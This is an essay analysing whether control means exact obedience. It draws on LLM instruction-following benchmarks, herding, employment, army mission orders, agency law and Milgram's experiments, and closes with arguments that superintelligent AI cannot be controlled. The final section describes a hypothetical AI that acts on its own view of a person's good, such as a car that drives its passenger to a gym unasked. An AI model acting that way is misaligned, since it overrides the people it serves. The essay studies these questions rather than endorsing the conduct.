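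It also helps to distinguish a limited agent, which fails instructions that are hard for it, from an unwilling one, which fails instructions it dislikes. The assistant who skipped only the errands he disapproved of was unwilling. Offering a reward is one rough test. If a dog ignores "come" until its owner takes out a biscuit, it probably understood the word already. If a child still doesn't tie her laces when she is promised sweets, she probably can't, and her father should stop telling her to.

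### The arithmetic of perfect compliance

If lapses are independent, the chance of carrying out all n instructions is p<sup>n</sup>, where p is the probability of carrying out each one. This is why the assistant with p = 0.99 had only a 37 per cent chance of a perfect month. The chance falls below a half at 69 instructions when p is 0.99, at 14 when p is 0.95, and at 7 when p is 0.9. To have a 95 per cent chance of carrying out all of 100 instructions, an agent must lapse no more than about once in two thousand instructions on average.

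How often an agent follows every instruction depends greatly on whether its lapses are independent. Suppose an employer gives two assistants a hundred instructions a day. The first has a 1 per cent chance of missing each instruction, independently of the others. The second follows every instruction except on one day in a hundred, when he is ill and does nothing. Both carry out 99 per cent of their instructions on average, but the first has a perfect day only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the second. If control requires a perfect day, the employer controls the second assistant far more often. She might still prefer the first if she can tolerate a late parcel on most days but not a day when nobody opens the shop.

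This formula can be compared with results from language models. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, which has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays while obeying between 10 and 160 rules. The rules covered things like the essay's length, its first word, and words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 160 essays for each number of rules. The last two columns below are calculated from Eliav's results, assuming that failures are independent and the rules are equally difficult.

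| Rules | Essays that met every rule | Reliability per rule that this implies | Perfect essays if reliability had stayed at its first level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 99.4% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 98.6% | 88% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 96.5% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | – | 60% |

Perfect compliance therefore disappears much faster than the formula predicts with a fixed p. Extra rules give the model more chances to fail, and they also seem to make it less likely to follow each one. The effect is probably stronger than it appears in the table, because Eliav mostly added simple rules about single words.

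Vasileva tested fifteen models with up to twelve instructions at once, leaving out combinations that conflicted. Whether a model failed one instruction was nearly independent of whether it failed another. The best model, GPT-5.5, satisfied all its instructions less than half the time once it was given seven, and twelve of the fifteen models fell below half with three or fewer. With eight instructions, the models overall satisfied 41 per cent of the individual instructions, but only 5.7 per cent of their responses satisfied all eight.

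Raising 0.41 to the eighth power gives about 0.08 per cent, far below 5.7 per cent. The gap probably arises because 41 per cent is an average over strong and weak models and over easy and hard instructions. If half the models always complied and half never did, they would satisfy 50 per cent of individual instructions, and 50 per cent of their responses would also be perfect. An average rate of obedience therefore doesn't determine how often a group of controlees obeys perfectly.

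How well an agent follows instructions also depends on how the controller arranges them. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested seventeen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on drafting documents. Some tasks tied each instruction to one section of the document, and others applied every instruction to the whole. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when instructions were tied to sections and 0.71 when they applied to the whole document, even though the whole-document tasks had far fewer instructions. No model scored above 0.85 on the whole-document tasks. These are average scores, so they don't show how often a draft satisfied every instruction, and they rely partly on a model judge that agreed imperfectly with human judges. Still, the result suggests that the father could say "shoes" while holding the shoes, instead of giving his daughter three jobs at once.

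The earlier and better-known test, Distyl AI's *IFScale*, had twenty models write a business report containing a list of keywords. Kutomanov reports that with 500 keywords the best model included 68 per cent of them, and that most errors with so many keywords were omissions. Under the strict definition, a manager who gets a report with 340 of her 500 keywords has no more control over it than if it contained none. She could reasonably complain about the missing words, but she could still read the report, point out what was missing and ask for another draft.

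She may need to help with that second draft. Vasileva found that letting models correct their own work, or try again up to five times, postponed the collapse by only one or two instructions. So a controller can't assume that a reminder to "check everything" will overcome the models' limits. But these tests all concern things like word counts, headings and keywords, so they don't show whether a model would stop when someone told it to.

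### Herding sheep without instructing them

A shepherd with a dog can put a flock of sheep through a gate, even though the sheep don't understand "go through the gate". *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) describes this as hierarchical control. The handler gives the dog a few short commands, such as "come-bye", which means "circle the flock clockwise". The dog makes the fine adjustments, and the sheep respond only to what is near them, moving towards one another and away from the dog.

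Daniel Strömbom and colleagues built a computer model of how the dog does this. *Disturbances in Influence of a Shepherding Agent* (2020) sets out its rules, which are surprisingly simple. At each step, the dog checks how far every sheep is from the centre of the flock:

- If all the sheep are close enough to the centre, the dog goes to a point behind the flock, on the line that runs from the target through the centre. The sheep move away from it, and so towards the target. This is *driving*.
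- If some sheep has strayed too far, the dog goes to a point behind the furthest one, on the line that runs from the centre through that sheep. The stray moves away from the dog, and so back towards the others. This is *collecting*.

The dog also makes small random movements so that it doesn't get stuck. How far is "too far" depends on the number of sheep.

In this model, nobody instructs the sheep, and no sheep has any representation of the target. If the shepherd had to command each of 200 sheep separately, and each independently obeyed 99 per cent of commands, the whole flock would obey a given command only about 13 per cent of the time. He does better by using two tendencies that sheep already have.

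A shepherd's control depends on the animals' own tendencies. *Shepherding control and herdability in complex multiagent systems* (2023) notes that when there are fewer herders than animals, proposed solutions often assume that the animals flock together. If they scattered instead, the dog would have to fetch them more or less one at a time. Even with flocking, control has limits. *Optimal Control Strategies for Multi-Agent Sheep Herding* (2025) reports that the dogs in Strömbom's model often fail when the sheep greatly outnumber them.

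The dog's rules needn't be fixed in advance either. *Emergent Strategies for Shepherding a Flock* (2022) models a shepherd that repels the animals and tries to keep them together while moving them. Three styles of herding emerge, depending on the size of the herd and the shepherd's speed. Because these models simulate idealised sheep, they explain how control without instructions can work, but not how often a real dog succeeds.

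The handler's control over the dog fits the strict definition fairly well on the scope reading, because choosing a distance and a speed is an ordinary means of circling a flock. He keeps the dog to control the sheep, but his control over them doesn't fit the definition at all because, like the fungus's control over the ant, it involves no instructions.

A controlee's limits can also help the controller, as in herding. Sheep are easy to steer because they respond to an approaching dog in the same few ways. They would be much harder to load onto a lorry if they understood what it was for.

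### When the controller is the limited one

Controllers can also lack the memory, foresight and understanding needed to give complete instructions. Suppose a mother leaves her son with a babysitter. If ten yes-or-no circumstances might matter (a fever, a power cut, a stranger at the door), they can combine in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways. With twenty there are more than a million. She can't write an instruction for each combination, so she writes "ring me if anything worries you". This covers most of them by letting the sitter decide what is worrying. Had she insisted on the "only" condition, a sitter with no instructions about power cuts would not be allowed to do anything about one.

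A controller may also be limited in how closely she can watch. For Chin and colleagues, the capacity that control requires includes how often a controller can intervene as well as how forcefully. A father is strong enough to carry a toddler away from a road, but he may not keep the toddler safe if he looks up from his phone only once a minute.

The harder case is a controller who understands much less than the controlee. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the philosopher and computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants could somehow make humans serve ant interests, as people hope to make highly intelligent AI serve human interests. He asks what the ants could sensibly have the humans do, setting aside how the ants could manage this and whether the humans would rebel. He answers with a series of invented memoirs by humans who serve the ants in different ways.

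In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, and do nothing beyond those tasks. Of the memoirs, this one is closest to the strict definition. When a disease strikes, the colonies collapse because the humans have never studied disease and the ants can't tell them to. In another memoir, the humans may study freely and act on what they learn, but only in ways that ants could recognise. They can lead infected ants away from the nest but can't develop an antifungal treatment, and many colonies still collapse.

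Giving the humans more freedom creates other problems. In one version, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they farm anteaters to release and kill. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and ends up building spaceships for ants. Conitzer doubts that the council's question always has an answer, because an ant that could understand spaceships would be a very different ant.

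Conitzer asks how to make a superior intelligence serve an inferior one well, but the memoirs also bear on how to define control. The ants in the first memoir control the humans in the strictest sense, at least within the tasks that ants can conceive of, but they don't control whether their colonies survive. The council in the last memoir is more useful to the ants, but it has to guess at their wishes rather than follow their instructions. Exact obedience therefore limits a controlee to helping in ways the controller can think of.

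The analogy exaggerates the difficulty in ordinary cases, as Conitzer partly acknowledges. He considers the possibility that future AI will be only somewhat beyond human understanding, so that people could still contribute usefully to decisions with effort and help. A homeowner is in that position with her electrician. She can't tell him which wires to connect, but unlike the ants, she can ask what he is doing, get a second opinion, and tell him to leave. A limited controller's ability to keep control depends a great deal on whether she can question the controlee and check its answers, but the strict definition doesn't require that she can do either.

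### Choosing without carrying out

An agent can be free to choose what should happen and still not get it, because of its own limits or those of the agent carrying out the choice. Tummala and Hartmann (2026), in *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*, examine this in people, animals and machines that gather information through the senses. They use "agentic control" for choosing how to sense, and distinguish it from carrying out the movements. In delegated sensing, one agent chooses and another executes, as when a person operates a robot arm from a distance. The operator keeps authority over the sensing, but signal delays, a lack of touch information or the robot's limitations may prevent her from getting everything she chooses.

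Tummala and Hartmann describe an experiment that shows choosing a movement can be separated from executing it. Participants tried to tell shapes apart by touch. In one condition they chose the movements, but an experimenter moved their hand for them. In the other they moved their own hand along a path that the experimenter had chosen. They did better when they chose the movements. When the task was to follow a maze by touch, though, participants did worse when they chose the route than when they followed a prescribed one.

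The case of the robot operator is a problem for the "all" condition. If she tells the arm to press gently and it can't measure pressure, it fails to follow her instruction, but nobody else has taken over the decision. If the robot could press gently but pressed hard for reasons of its own, it would be competing with her for authority.

Still, this kind of authority is not enough for control. Tummala and Hartmann treat limits on the available choices as limits on agentic control, which seems right. If the connection gets so poor that the arm can do nothing the operator chooses, she has authority but no control, like the officer whose troops have stopped obeying him.

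### Counting only what the controlee can do

One of three natural ways to repair the strict definition for limited agents is to ignore instructions the controlee can't follow. If A is the set of things Y can do, the "all" condition becomes I ∩ A ⊆ D. The child's failure to tie her laces then no longer counts against her father's control of her, because she isn't able to tie them. If we apply the restriction to combinations of instructions, we also ignore pairs that can't be followed together.

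Forgetting and distraction are harder for the definition to handle. An assistant who forgets one errand in fifty is able to do each of them, so the missed errand is within his range and he fails the test. If we shrink his range because he can't reliably remember all fifty, then any lapse could show that an instruction was beyond him, and he could never fail the test because of a poor memory.

Under this repair, teaching an agent can also remove control over it. Suppose a dog can't fetch. When its owner says "fetch", it lies there, but the instruction doesn't count because the dog can't follow it, so her control is intact. After a month's training, the dog fetches four times out of five. The instruction now counts, so the one failure in five means that she lacks control. Sedating the dog so that it can't fetch would restore her control.

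Under the instruction-following definition, anyone who tells a stone to stay put has complete control over it. Chin and colleagues' requirement that a goal mustn't be a foregone conclusion excludes the stone, but not a controlee that can do very little. An old dog that can only sit or lie down may do each perfectly on command. Its owner then has complete control over its posture, but this is a limited kind of control. It is misleading to shorten this to "complete control over the dog" and compare the owner favourably with a shepherd.

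### Counting sincere attempts

We could instead require Y to *try* to carry out every instruction. This deals well with lack of skill. It also covers some misunderstandings, since the girl with her shoe on the wrong foot was trying to put her shoes on. It doesn't help with forgetting, because nobody can try to do something they have forgotten.

The repaired "only" condition would also need an exception for accidents. A child who tries to pour her own milk and spills it across the table has done something nobody told her to do, and it matters to her parents.

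Even with that excuse, the repair puts too much weight on effort. A captain in a storm might have a helmsman who has never steered before. He tries his hardest to carry out each order, but he turns the wheel the wrong way half the time and runs the ship onto the rocks. The captain controlled what the helmsman was trying to do, but she had little control over what he did and hardly any over the ship.

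Judging sincerity also requires knowing the controlee's mind, so an outsider can no longer check for control from the record alone. The biscuit test provides some evidence, but it changes the situation it is meant to reveal. Vasileva's partial scores are a more modest substitute. A model gets credit for 48 words out of 50, and nobody has to judge whether it was trying.

### Making obedience a matter of degree

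The remaining way to repair the definition is to replace "all" with a proportion, so that X has control to degree 0.99 if Y carries out 99 of 100 instructions. Like the philosophers' accounts of degrees of control, this accommodates every limited agent, whatever the reason it fails to follow an instruction. It also avoids the absurd result that X has control if Y runs every errand in a month but none if Y forgets one.

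Measuring control by the proportion of instructions obeyed treats all instructions alike. Suppose a toddler obeys 95 of her father's 100 instructions, and the five she ignores are all "stop" at the edge of a road. He would rather she obeyed only 60 but always stopped. We could give the important instructions more weight, but those weights have to come from what the father cares about, not from the list of instructions.

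The score also depends on which instructions the controller gives. In Goldstein and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 when instructions applied to a section and 0.71 when they applied to the whole document. A dog owner could score even higher by saying "lie down" only when the dog was already looking for its bed. Like Shepherd's success rates, a figure such as 0.96 is informative only if the set of circumstances it covers is stated and well chosen.

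With those additions, the proportion is a reasonable measure of how obedient a limited agent is, and it is the most useful of the three repairs. However, it gives up the "if and only if" in the definition. A missed instruction now lowers the degree of control, and anyone who concludes that no control is left has to show that the reduction is large enough.

None of the three repairs to the definition works for the sheep. Even if the shepherd can put them in whichever field he likes, he gives them no instructions. There are therefore no instructions within their range and none for them to attempt, and the proportion they carry out is 0/0, which is undefined.

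## How employers, armies and the law of agency control people

Unlike a shepherd's flock, the people whom employers and officers direct understand instructions, remember most of them and have usually agreed to follow them. If control were exact obedience, we would expect institutions that depend on control to define it that way and to aim for it.

Employers, armies and the law of agency mostly don't require exact obedience. The management scholar John Child defines organisational control as using power to achieve specified goals through organised effort, a definition that doesn't mention instructions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Control Function of Management* explains that managers need controls because staff are sometimes unable or unwilling to act in the organisation's interest. Controls in this sense are ways of coping with people who won't get everything right, but under the instruction-following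 definition, a manager doesn't control such staff.

### The orders an employee will accept

Chester Barnard, a telephone company executive who wrote about management in the 1930s, held that an order has authority only if the person receiving it accepts it. According to The Business Professor's *Acceptance Theory of Authority*, he divided orders into three classes: those employees refuse, those they might accept or refuse, and those they carry out because they fall within their "zone of indifference". A secretary in a law firm, for example, will type a letter or book a train without wondering whether she ought to. She may hesitate if a partner asks her to collect his dry-cleaning, and refuse if he asks her to shred evidence.

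Using this zone as the class of possible instructions that the stronger version of the strict definition needs raises the same problem as a "normal range" that leaves out whatever the controlee refuses to do. A mutinous crew that will still accept the order to eat dinner would be under its captain's perfect control within its zone. We therefore also need to know how wide the zone is, which is a matter of degree.

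Barnard's view also faces the objection that bosses, not subordinates, have the last word. *The Concept of Authority* suggests that both can have the last word, subordinates on where the boundary of the zone lies and bosses on what is done inside it. The secretary decides which kinds of order she will accept, perhaps to keep her job, and the partner decides which acceptable tasks she does today.

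### Buying the right to choose later

The economist Herbert Simon modelled this arrangement mathematically in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). The buyer in a sales contract pays for a particular task, whereas a worker under an employment contract accepts a wage in return for letting the employer choose later from a set of tasks. *Complexity and Contract* summarises the advantage as the ability to delay the decision until the uncertainty has gone.

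Suppose a shopkeeper needs a worker either to serve customers or to unload deliveries, and learns only in the morning which matters more. Serving is worth £100 to her on a busy day and £60 on a quiet one, while unloading is worth £60 on a busy day and £100 on a quiet one. Busy and quiet days are equally common. A day of serving costs the worker £20 in effort and inconvenience, and a day of unloading costs him £30. The roof also always needs some mending, which is worth £105 to her on any day but costs him £70 because he is afraid of heights.

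| What the contract allows | Average value to the shop | Average cost to the worker | Gain for them to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving only | £80 | £20 | £60 |
| Unloading only | £80 | £30 | £50 |
| Shopkeeper chooses serving or unloading | £100 | £25 | £75 |
| Shopkeeper may also choose the roof | £105 | £70 | £35 |

If they agree on a suitable wage, the employer and the worker are both better off when she can choose between serving and unloading than when he always does one or the other. They are worse off if she can also send him onto the roof. Once the wage is agreed, his fear doesn't affect her, so she sends him up there every day. Because he expects this, he will demand a much higher wage in advance. Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt describe this as a trade-off between flexibility and the employer's temptation to abuse her authority. Both sides therefore have a reason to limit her authority.

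The shopkeeper is paying for the power to give instructions she hasn't thought of yet, which supports the stronger version of the strict definition over the simple one. But her power doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. If the worker does the wrong one of the two tasks on one day in ten, the average gain falls from £75 to £71. Her authority is still better than a contract that covers only serving, unless he gets it wrong on more than three days in eight.

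The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz doubted that employers have any special power over employees. In their view, telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer which brand of tuna you want, because if either refuses, you can only take your money elsewhere. They were right that an employer's sanctions are often weak and depend on the labour market. A typist with no other prospects fears dismissal much more than one with three job offers, even if both have signed the same contract. But unlike the grocer, the typist has more or less agreed in advance to do what she is asked, so her employer can change her work without making a new bargain each time.

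### Working to rule

Exact obedience can also defeat the employer's purpose. In July 1968 the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization, a new American union, began what it called Operation Air Safety, telling its members to keep strictly to the official minimum distances between aircraft. Staff at busy airports had been letting aircraft fly closer together to keep traffic moving. Once they followed the rules of their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration, long delays built up.

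If we treat the rules as the instructions, the staff followed their instructions more closely once the slowdown began. By the strict definition, the Administration came closer to controlling its staff just as it lost much of its control over the traffic.

A defender could say that the staff were disobeying an unwritten instruction to keep aircraft moving. If so, that instruction conflicted with the written ones at the busiest times, and nobody could have obeyed them all. The Administration had relied on its staff to decide how closely to follow each one.

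It also matters whose instructions the staff were following. The union told them to follow the employer's rules, so their spacing of aircraft matched the instructions of both. But the union, unlike the employer, could have ended the slowdown by telling the staff to stop. The stronger version of the definition can explain this difference, so the dispute counts mainly against the simple version.

Working to rule is an effective threat because most organisations depend on employees to do more than they must. In a later paper, Simon (1991) asked why employees do so and why they show initiative. Naidu's introduction to that paper, *What Simon Says*, lists loyalty and identification with a group among the things Simon thought organisations produce and economists had neglected. An employee who identifies with the firm looks for things that need doing. An employer who enforced the "only" condition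 would have to forbid this.

### Stating the purpose and leaving the method

Modern armies, unlike employers, can imprison people for disobedience, but they often give their officers a purpose and let them decide how to achieve it. The American Interest's *Mission Orders and Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2013) uses the US Army as an example of how an organisation can delegate to people with local knowledge while keeping overall control. It argues that organisations need to delegate more as they grow larger and more complex, and as their surroundings demand more skill.

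In a mission order, a commander tells a subordinate what to achieve and leaves the method open. The commander's intent states the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist at its end, so that subordinates can still act sensibly if the plan fails and they can't reach the commander. US Army doctrine calls acting this way "disciplined initiative" and treats it as a duty.

Suppose a colonel orders a captain to hold a bridge and explains that the enemy must not cross the river before dark. That afternoon, after her radio has failed, the captain learns that enemy engineers are laying a pontoon bridge two miles upstream. She leaves a few soldiers at the bridge and takes the rest upstream. By the strict definition, the colonel has lost control of her, because she did something important that he hadn't ordered. By the same definition, he would have kept control if she had stayed at the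 bridge while the enemy crossed upstream.

The colonel's intent also limits what she may do. If she left the river to capture an enemy supply depot, she would be using her initiative for a purpose that wasn't the colonel's. Doctrine wouldn't protect her, even if the raid succeeded. Mission command therefore keeps something like the "only" condition, but applies it to purposes instead of acts.

There is a good case for detailed orders too. If the artillery will shell a hill until 6.00 and the infantry should reach it at 6.05, a platoon that sees an opening and arrives at 5.50 walks into its own side's shells. The colonel may also know something he can't tell the captain, for example that his own tanks need the bridge tomorrow. Initiative from untrained subordinates may be worse than none. Officers can also misunderstand a purpose as they pass it down the ranks. If each of four officers passes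 it on correctly with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it arrives intact only about 66 per cent of the time. A map reference and a time are easier to repeat and check than a purpose.

Armies come closest to wanting exact obedience with nuclear weapons. Planners call this requirement "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and never otherwise. This is almost the same as "all and only". But armies don't leave it to the crew's obedience. Many American weapons have coded locks, and rules require two people to act together. These measures limit what any one person can do, which makes the crew more like the lamp with its on-off switch.

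### Sending a document by overnight mail

In the law of agency, an agent, such as a buyer, broker or lawyer, acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, quote the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. Under that definition, both sides must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. The rest of agency law gives some idea of what kind of control this is.

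An agent has *implied authority* to do whatever he reasonably understands his task to require. Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail but doesn't say which service to use, so he has implied authority to choose one. Suppose she adds that the document must arrive by 10 a.m. and that he may spend up to $100. UPS costs $95 and the US Postal Service costs $75, but he picks UPS because the Postal Service has been unreliable lately. Riedl and Desai think the law would probably treat this choice as authorised, although he could have saved her $20.

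Suppose a principal authorises her agent to spend up to $100 on having a document delivered, and he spends $150. He may have to pay the extra $50 himself, in which case she pays only the $100 she authorised, as if he had obeyed. The strict definition implies that she had no control over him in this task. Under agency law, however, she keeps her right to control him, and his liability gives him a reason to keep to the limit next time. Holding him liable only works if he can afford the $50, and it wouldn't help her much if the document had arrived too late.

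*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a principal who sets no spending limit. At three in the afternoon she tells her assistant that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before he can ask anything. He chooses FedEx at $150, although UPS would cost $100 and the post $75. Desai and Riedl think he probably had implied authority, given the urgency and the lack of direction, in which case she has to reimburse the full $150. Her silence about the price therefore gave him some discretion, and she has to accept the reasonable results.

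Implied authority can extend well beyond the words of the instruction. Desai and Riedl cite a 1999 Texas case in which a company had authorised someone to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant. The court held that this included authority to arrange the workers' housing and transport. On the scope reading of the "only" condition, such arrangements are an ordinary means of recruiting for a remote plant, so the strict definition can accommodate them. But someone still has to decide what is reasonable, and in law that is often an outside judge.

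Even detailed instructions leave some discretion, because the agent has to interpret them when acting. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) raises this problem for AI agents, software that carries out tasks for a user. In one example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform, how often it should ask for consent, and whether it may delegate. Common practice answers most questions like these for overnight mail, but there may be no common practice for a task this open. Desai and Riedl add that legal penalties give human agents a reason to stay within their authority, but don't work on software in the same way.

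### The right to assess, instruct and dismiss

Desai and Riedl quote a comment in the *Restatement* on the principal's right of control. Throughout the relationship, she must be able to assess the agent's performance, give him instructions and end his authority, but the comment doesn't require him to comply perfectly. These three abilities correspond to three of Nyholm's dimensions of control: monitoring, intervening and stopping.

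Each right depends on the others. A principal who can't assess the agent's work doesn't know when to instruct him, and one who can assess it but not instruct him can only watch him make mistakes. Dismissal is the most drastic of the three rights, but as Desai and Riedl point out, it only prevents future harm. A principal who dismisses her broker after he has lost her savings keeps him from doing more damage but doesn't get the savings back.

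The agent also owes the principal loyalty. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. He finds them for $9,000, bills her for $10,000 and keeps the difference. She has received exactly what she asked for at the price she named, but he has broken his duty. She could have told him to pass on any discount, but according to the *Restatement*, the duty of loyalty makes it unnecessary to list every such instruction in advance. Like the commander's intent, this duty partly serves the same function as the "only" condition, because it limits the purposes for which the agent may act.

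The law limits the "all" condition too, since a principal can't authorise her agent to break the law. An agent who refuses to forge a signature is still legally under his principal's control.

Employment law uses "control" somewhat differently, to distinguish employees from independent contractors. In *Ashley Blankenship v. Necco, LLC* (2019), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied West Virginia law, under which judges pay particular attention to who controls how the work gets done. Employees and contractors both have to produce a satisfactory result, but an employer also has authority over an employee's methods. A homeowner who hires a roofer can reject a leaking roof but can't normally tell him which end to start from, while the roofer can tell his own employees where to start.

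This emphasis on method is closer to the strict definition than anything else in the law discussed here. But the court was concerned with power over the process, which an employer can have without using it. An employee who ignores half his instructions doesn't become an independent contractor. The two areas of law also disagree about how much power control requires. A homeowner selling her house may have the right to control her estate agent, in that she can refuse an offer or dismiss him, without controlling how he shows people round.

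### Did Milgram's experimenter control his participants?

The evidence so far has mostly concerned rules and rights rather than how people respond to orders. The psychologist Stanley Milgram studied those responses at Yale in the early 1960s. A participant, acting as "teacher", had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, raising the voltage each time. The learner was an actor and the shocks weren't real. When the participant hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on.

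According to Simply Psychology's *Milgram Experiment*, 65 per cent of participants in the baseline version gave shocks up to the maximum of 450 volts. Only about a fifth did so in a variation where the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Some of the others gave weaker shocks than the procedure required while assuring him that they were following it. A psychology textbook published by Macmillan reports that 93 per cent of 40 men complied when they only had to run the test while someone else gave the shocks.

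Recordings of Milgram's sessions suggest that the participants who went on to 450 volts were less obedient than they appear. Dolan (2016), in *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light on Stanley Milgram’s famous obedience*, describes a study of 117 participants in which both the obedient and the defiant tried to resist the experimenter. In a later study in *Political Psychology*, David Kaposi and David Sumeghy used 136 recordings from four conditions similar to the baseline to count how often participants broke the procedure (Petrova, 2026, *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*).

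For each shock, the teacher had to complete a sequence of five steps: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation if he left out a step or did it in a way that made the memory test pointless. None of the fully obedient participants followed the procedure throughout. On average, they broke it in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences. Participants who eventually refused broke it in 30.6 per cent of theirs before refusing, and several never broke it.

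Under the strict definition, therefore, the experimenter had no control over any of the people who gave every shock, which reverses the usual interpretation. Some of those who later refused to go on were the only participants who had followed all his instructions until then.

The experimenter had a good deal of control over whether the obedient participants gave shocks, since they all pressed the lever reliably. He had much less control over whether they tested anyone's memory. Their most common violation was to read the next question while the learner was screaming, which meant that the learner couldn't hear it, would get it wrong and would receive another shock. This fits Kelley's account, which allows the experimenter to control the session as a series of shocks without controlling it as a memory test.

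But the experimenter may have had more control over the test than he used. Petrova reports that he rarely corrected violations, so we can't tell from the recordings whether participants would have followed the procedure if he had insisted. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that his silence may itself have been coercive, because it left people in a situation where the stated rules no longer applied but the shocks had to continue. We also can't tell from the recordings whether people broke the rules because of stress, forgetfulness or a wish to get through the session.

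The experiments are otherwise a good test of control, because the experimenter told participants to do something they didn't want to do. Scientific American describes their acute discomfort and a reanalysis of Milgram's data that found most of them had believed the shocks were real. In another variation, the experimenter called a halt while the learner demanded to continue, and every participant stopped. Their use of the lever therefore depended on the experimenter's instructions, whether he told them to continue or stop. This is much better evidence of control than a workaholic staying late when an employer says to.

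The 65 per cent is a proportion of people, not the degree to which the experimenter controlled each of them. He might have controlled some almost completely and others hardly at all. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* makes the related objection that Milgram's own theory, in which participants shifted responsibility to the experimenter because of his status, doesn't explain why others refused in the same situation.

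### Do institutions settle for less than control?

A defender of the strict definition could accept all this and say that institutions settle for less than control because they can't get it. An employer would like an assistant who never forgets an errand, but she puts up with one who does, as people put up with cars that break down.

This is a good explanation of many failures of the "all" condition. If the assistant forgets 12 of his 600 errands a year, and each costs his employer £10, she loses £120. No sensible employer would hire a supervisor to save £120, but that doesn't mean she thinks the forgotten errands were under her control. Barnard observed that people violate authority so often that organisations accept it as a matter of course, but this doesn't mean the violations are harmless.

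The difficulty of preventing uninstructed acts is a poor explanation of why institutions welcome them. In 1968 the Federal Aviation Administration got exact compliance with its spacing rules at no extra cost, and was worse off as a result. An army can order a captain to do nothing beyond her written orders, and that would cost less than training her to use her judgement. If institutions merely tolerated initiative because they couldn't prevent it, they wouldn't spend money on encouraging it.

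A defender of the instruction-following definition may answer, correctly, that institutions need initiative only because they can't foresee everything. But when a controller knows enough at the time and a mistake would be disastrous, as with nuclear weapons, institutions try to ensure that people do close to all and only what they are told. They seem to choose how much exactness they want according to what is at stake, which is hard to explain if they want it everywhere and have simply given up on getting it.

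### What practice and legal usage can prove

Lawyers and managers use the word "control" competently, so their usage is good evidence of what it means. That usage counts strongly against defining control as exact obedience. Agency law requires the principal to have control over the agent but also allows the agent discretion, so most of that law would apply to nobody if control required exact obedience.

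But courts often need to decide who should bear a loss, and they shape their legal definitions to help with that. Desai and Riedl describe a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer he could have a discount. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and the tribunal rejected this. The ruling seems fair to the customer, but it doesn't show that the airline controlled what the chatbot told him.

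The law also deals mostly with rights. A principal whose agent has fled abroad with her money still has the right to instruct him, though she has no control over him. Finding out whether someone actually has control requires evidence of how people respond to instructions, such as that from Milgram's experiments.

Institutions that permit initiative also provide some of that evidence, since they regularly get ships built and letters delivered. But managers can be wrong about how much control they have. In Milgram's experiment, some participants told the experimenter over the telephone that they were raising the voltage when they weren't.

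## The strict definition in arguments that advanced AI cannot be controlled

A manager who overestimates her control over her staff can usually discover the mistake and correct it. Some writers on AI doubt that people could do the same with machines much more intelligent than themselves, and argue that nobody could control such machines at all. How much their arguments prove depends on what they mean by control.

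### Telling a car to stop

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He argues that people can't be certain of having both safety and control. He describes a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe as fully controllable, but his concern is with the hardest case, a superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) that keeps improving itself.

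His four types of control include the explicit, implicit and aligned control described earlier. He illustrates them with the ways a self-driving car might respond when a passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does | Yampolskiy's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | Unsafe, and fails when the order is a paradox |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road | Guarantees neither safety nor control |
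| Aligned | Guesses that the person wants a toilet, and drives to the next rest stop | Guarantees neither safety nor control |
| Delegated | Waits for no order, and stops at a gym because it believes the person would benefit from a workout | The car is in control, and its values may differ from the person's |

Explicit control comes closest to the strict definition, but Yampolskiy doesn't recommend it, partly because some people would give malicious orders.

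He also offers a proof that explicit control can't be complete. Suppose someone gives an explicitly controlled AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to carry out the order. Yampolskiy concludes that it is uncontrolled either way. The proof does show that nothing can carry out every order a person might give, but this has nothing to do with machines or intelligence. A sergeant who shouts "Disobey me!" at a well-drilled platoon hasn't lost control of it just because no platoon could carry out that order. The stronger version of the strict definition avoids the problem because it covers only instructions within the controlee's range.

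Yampolskiy's case against delegated control is better. His example is AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy replies that these improved people would be so unlike us that the AI would be serving somebody else. He adds that a superintelligent adviser's values would have to differ from ours for its advice to be of much use. That last claim is wrong, because a doctor can share her patient's goal of getting well and still know much more about how to achieve it. But he is right that a machine acting on its own view of what is good for people isn't under their control just because it means well.

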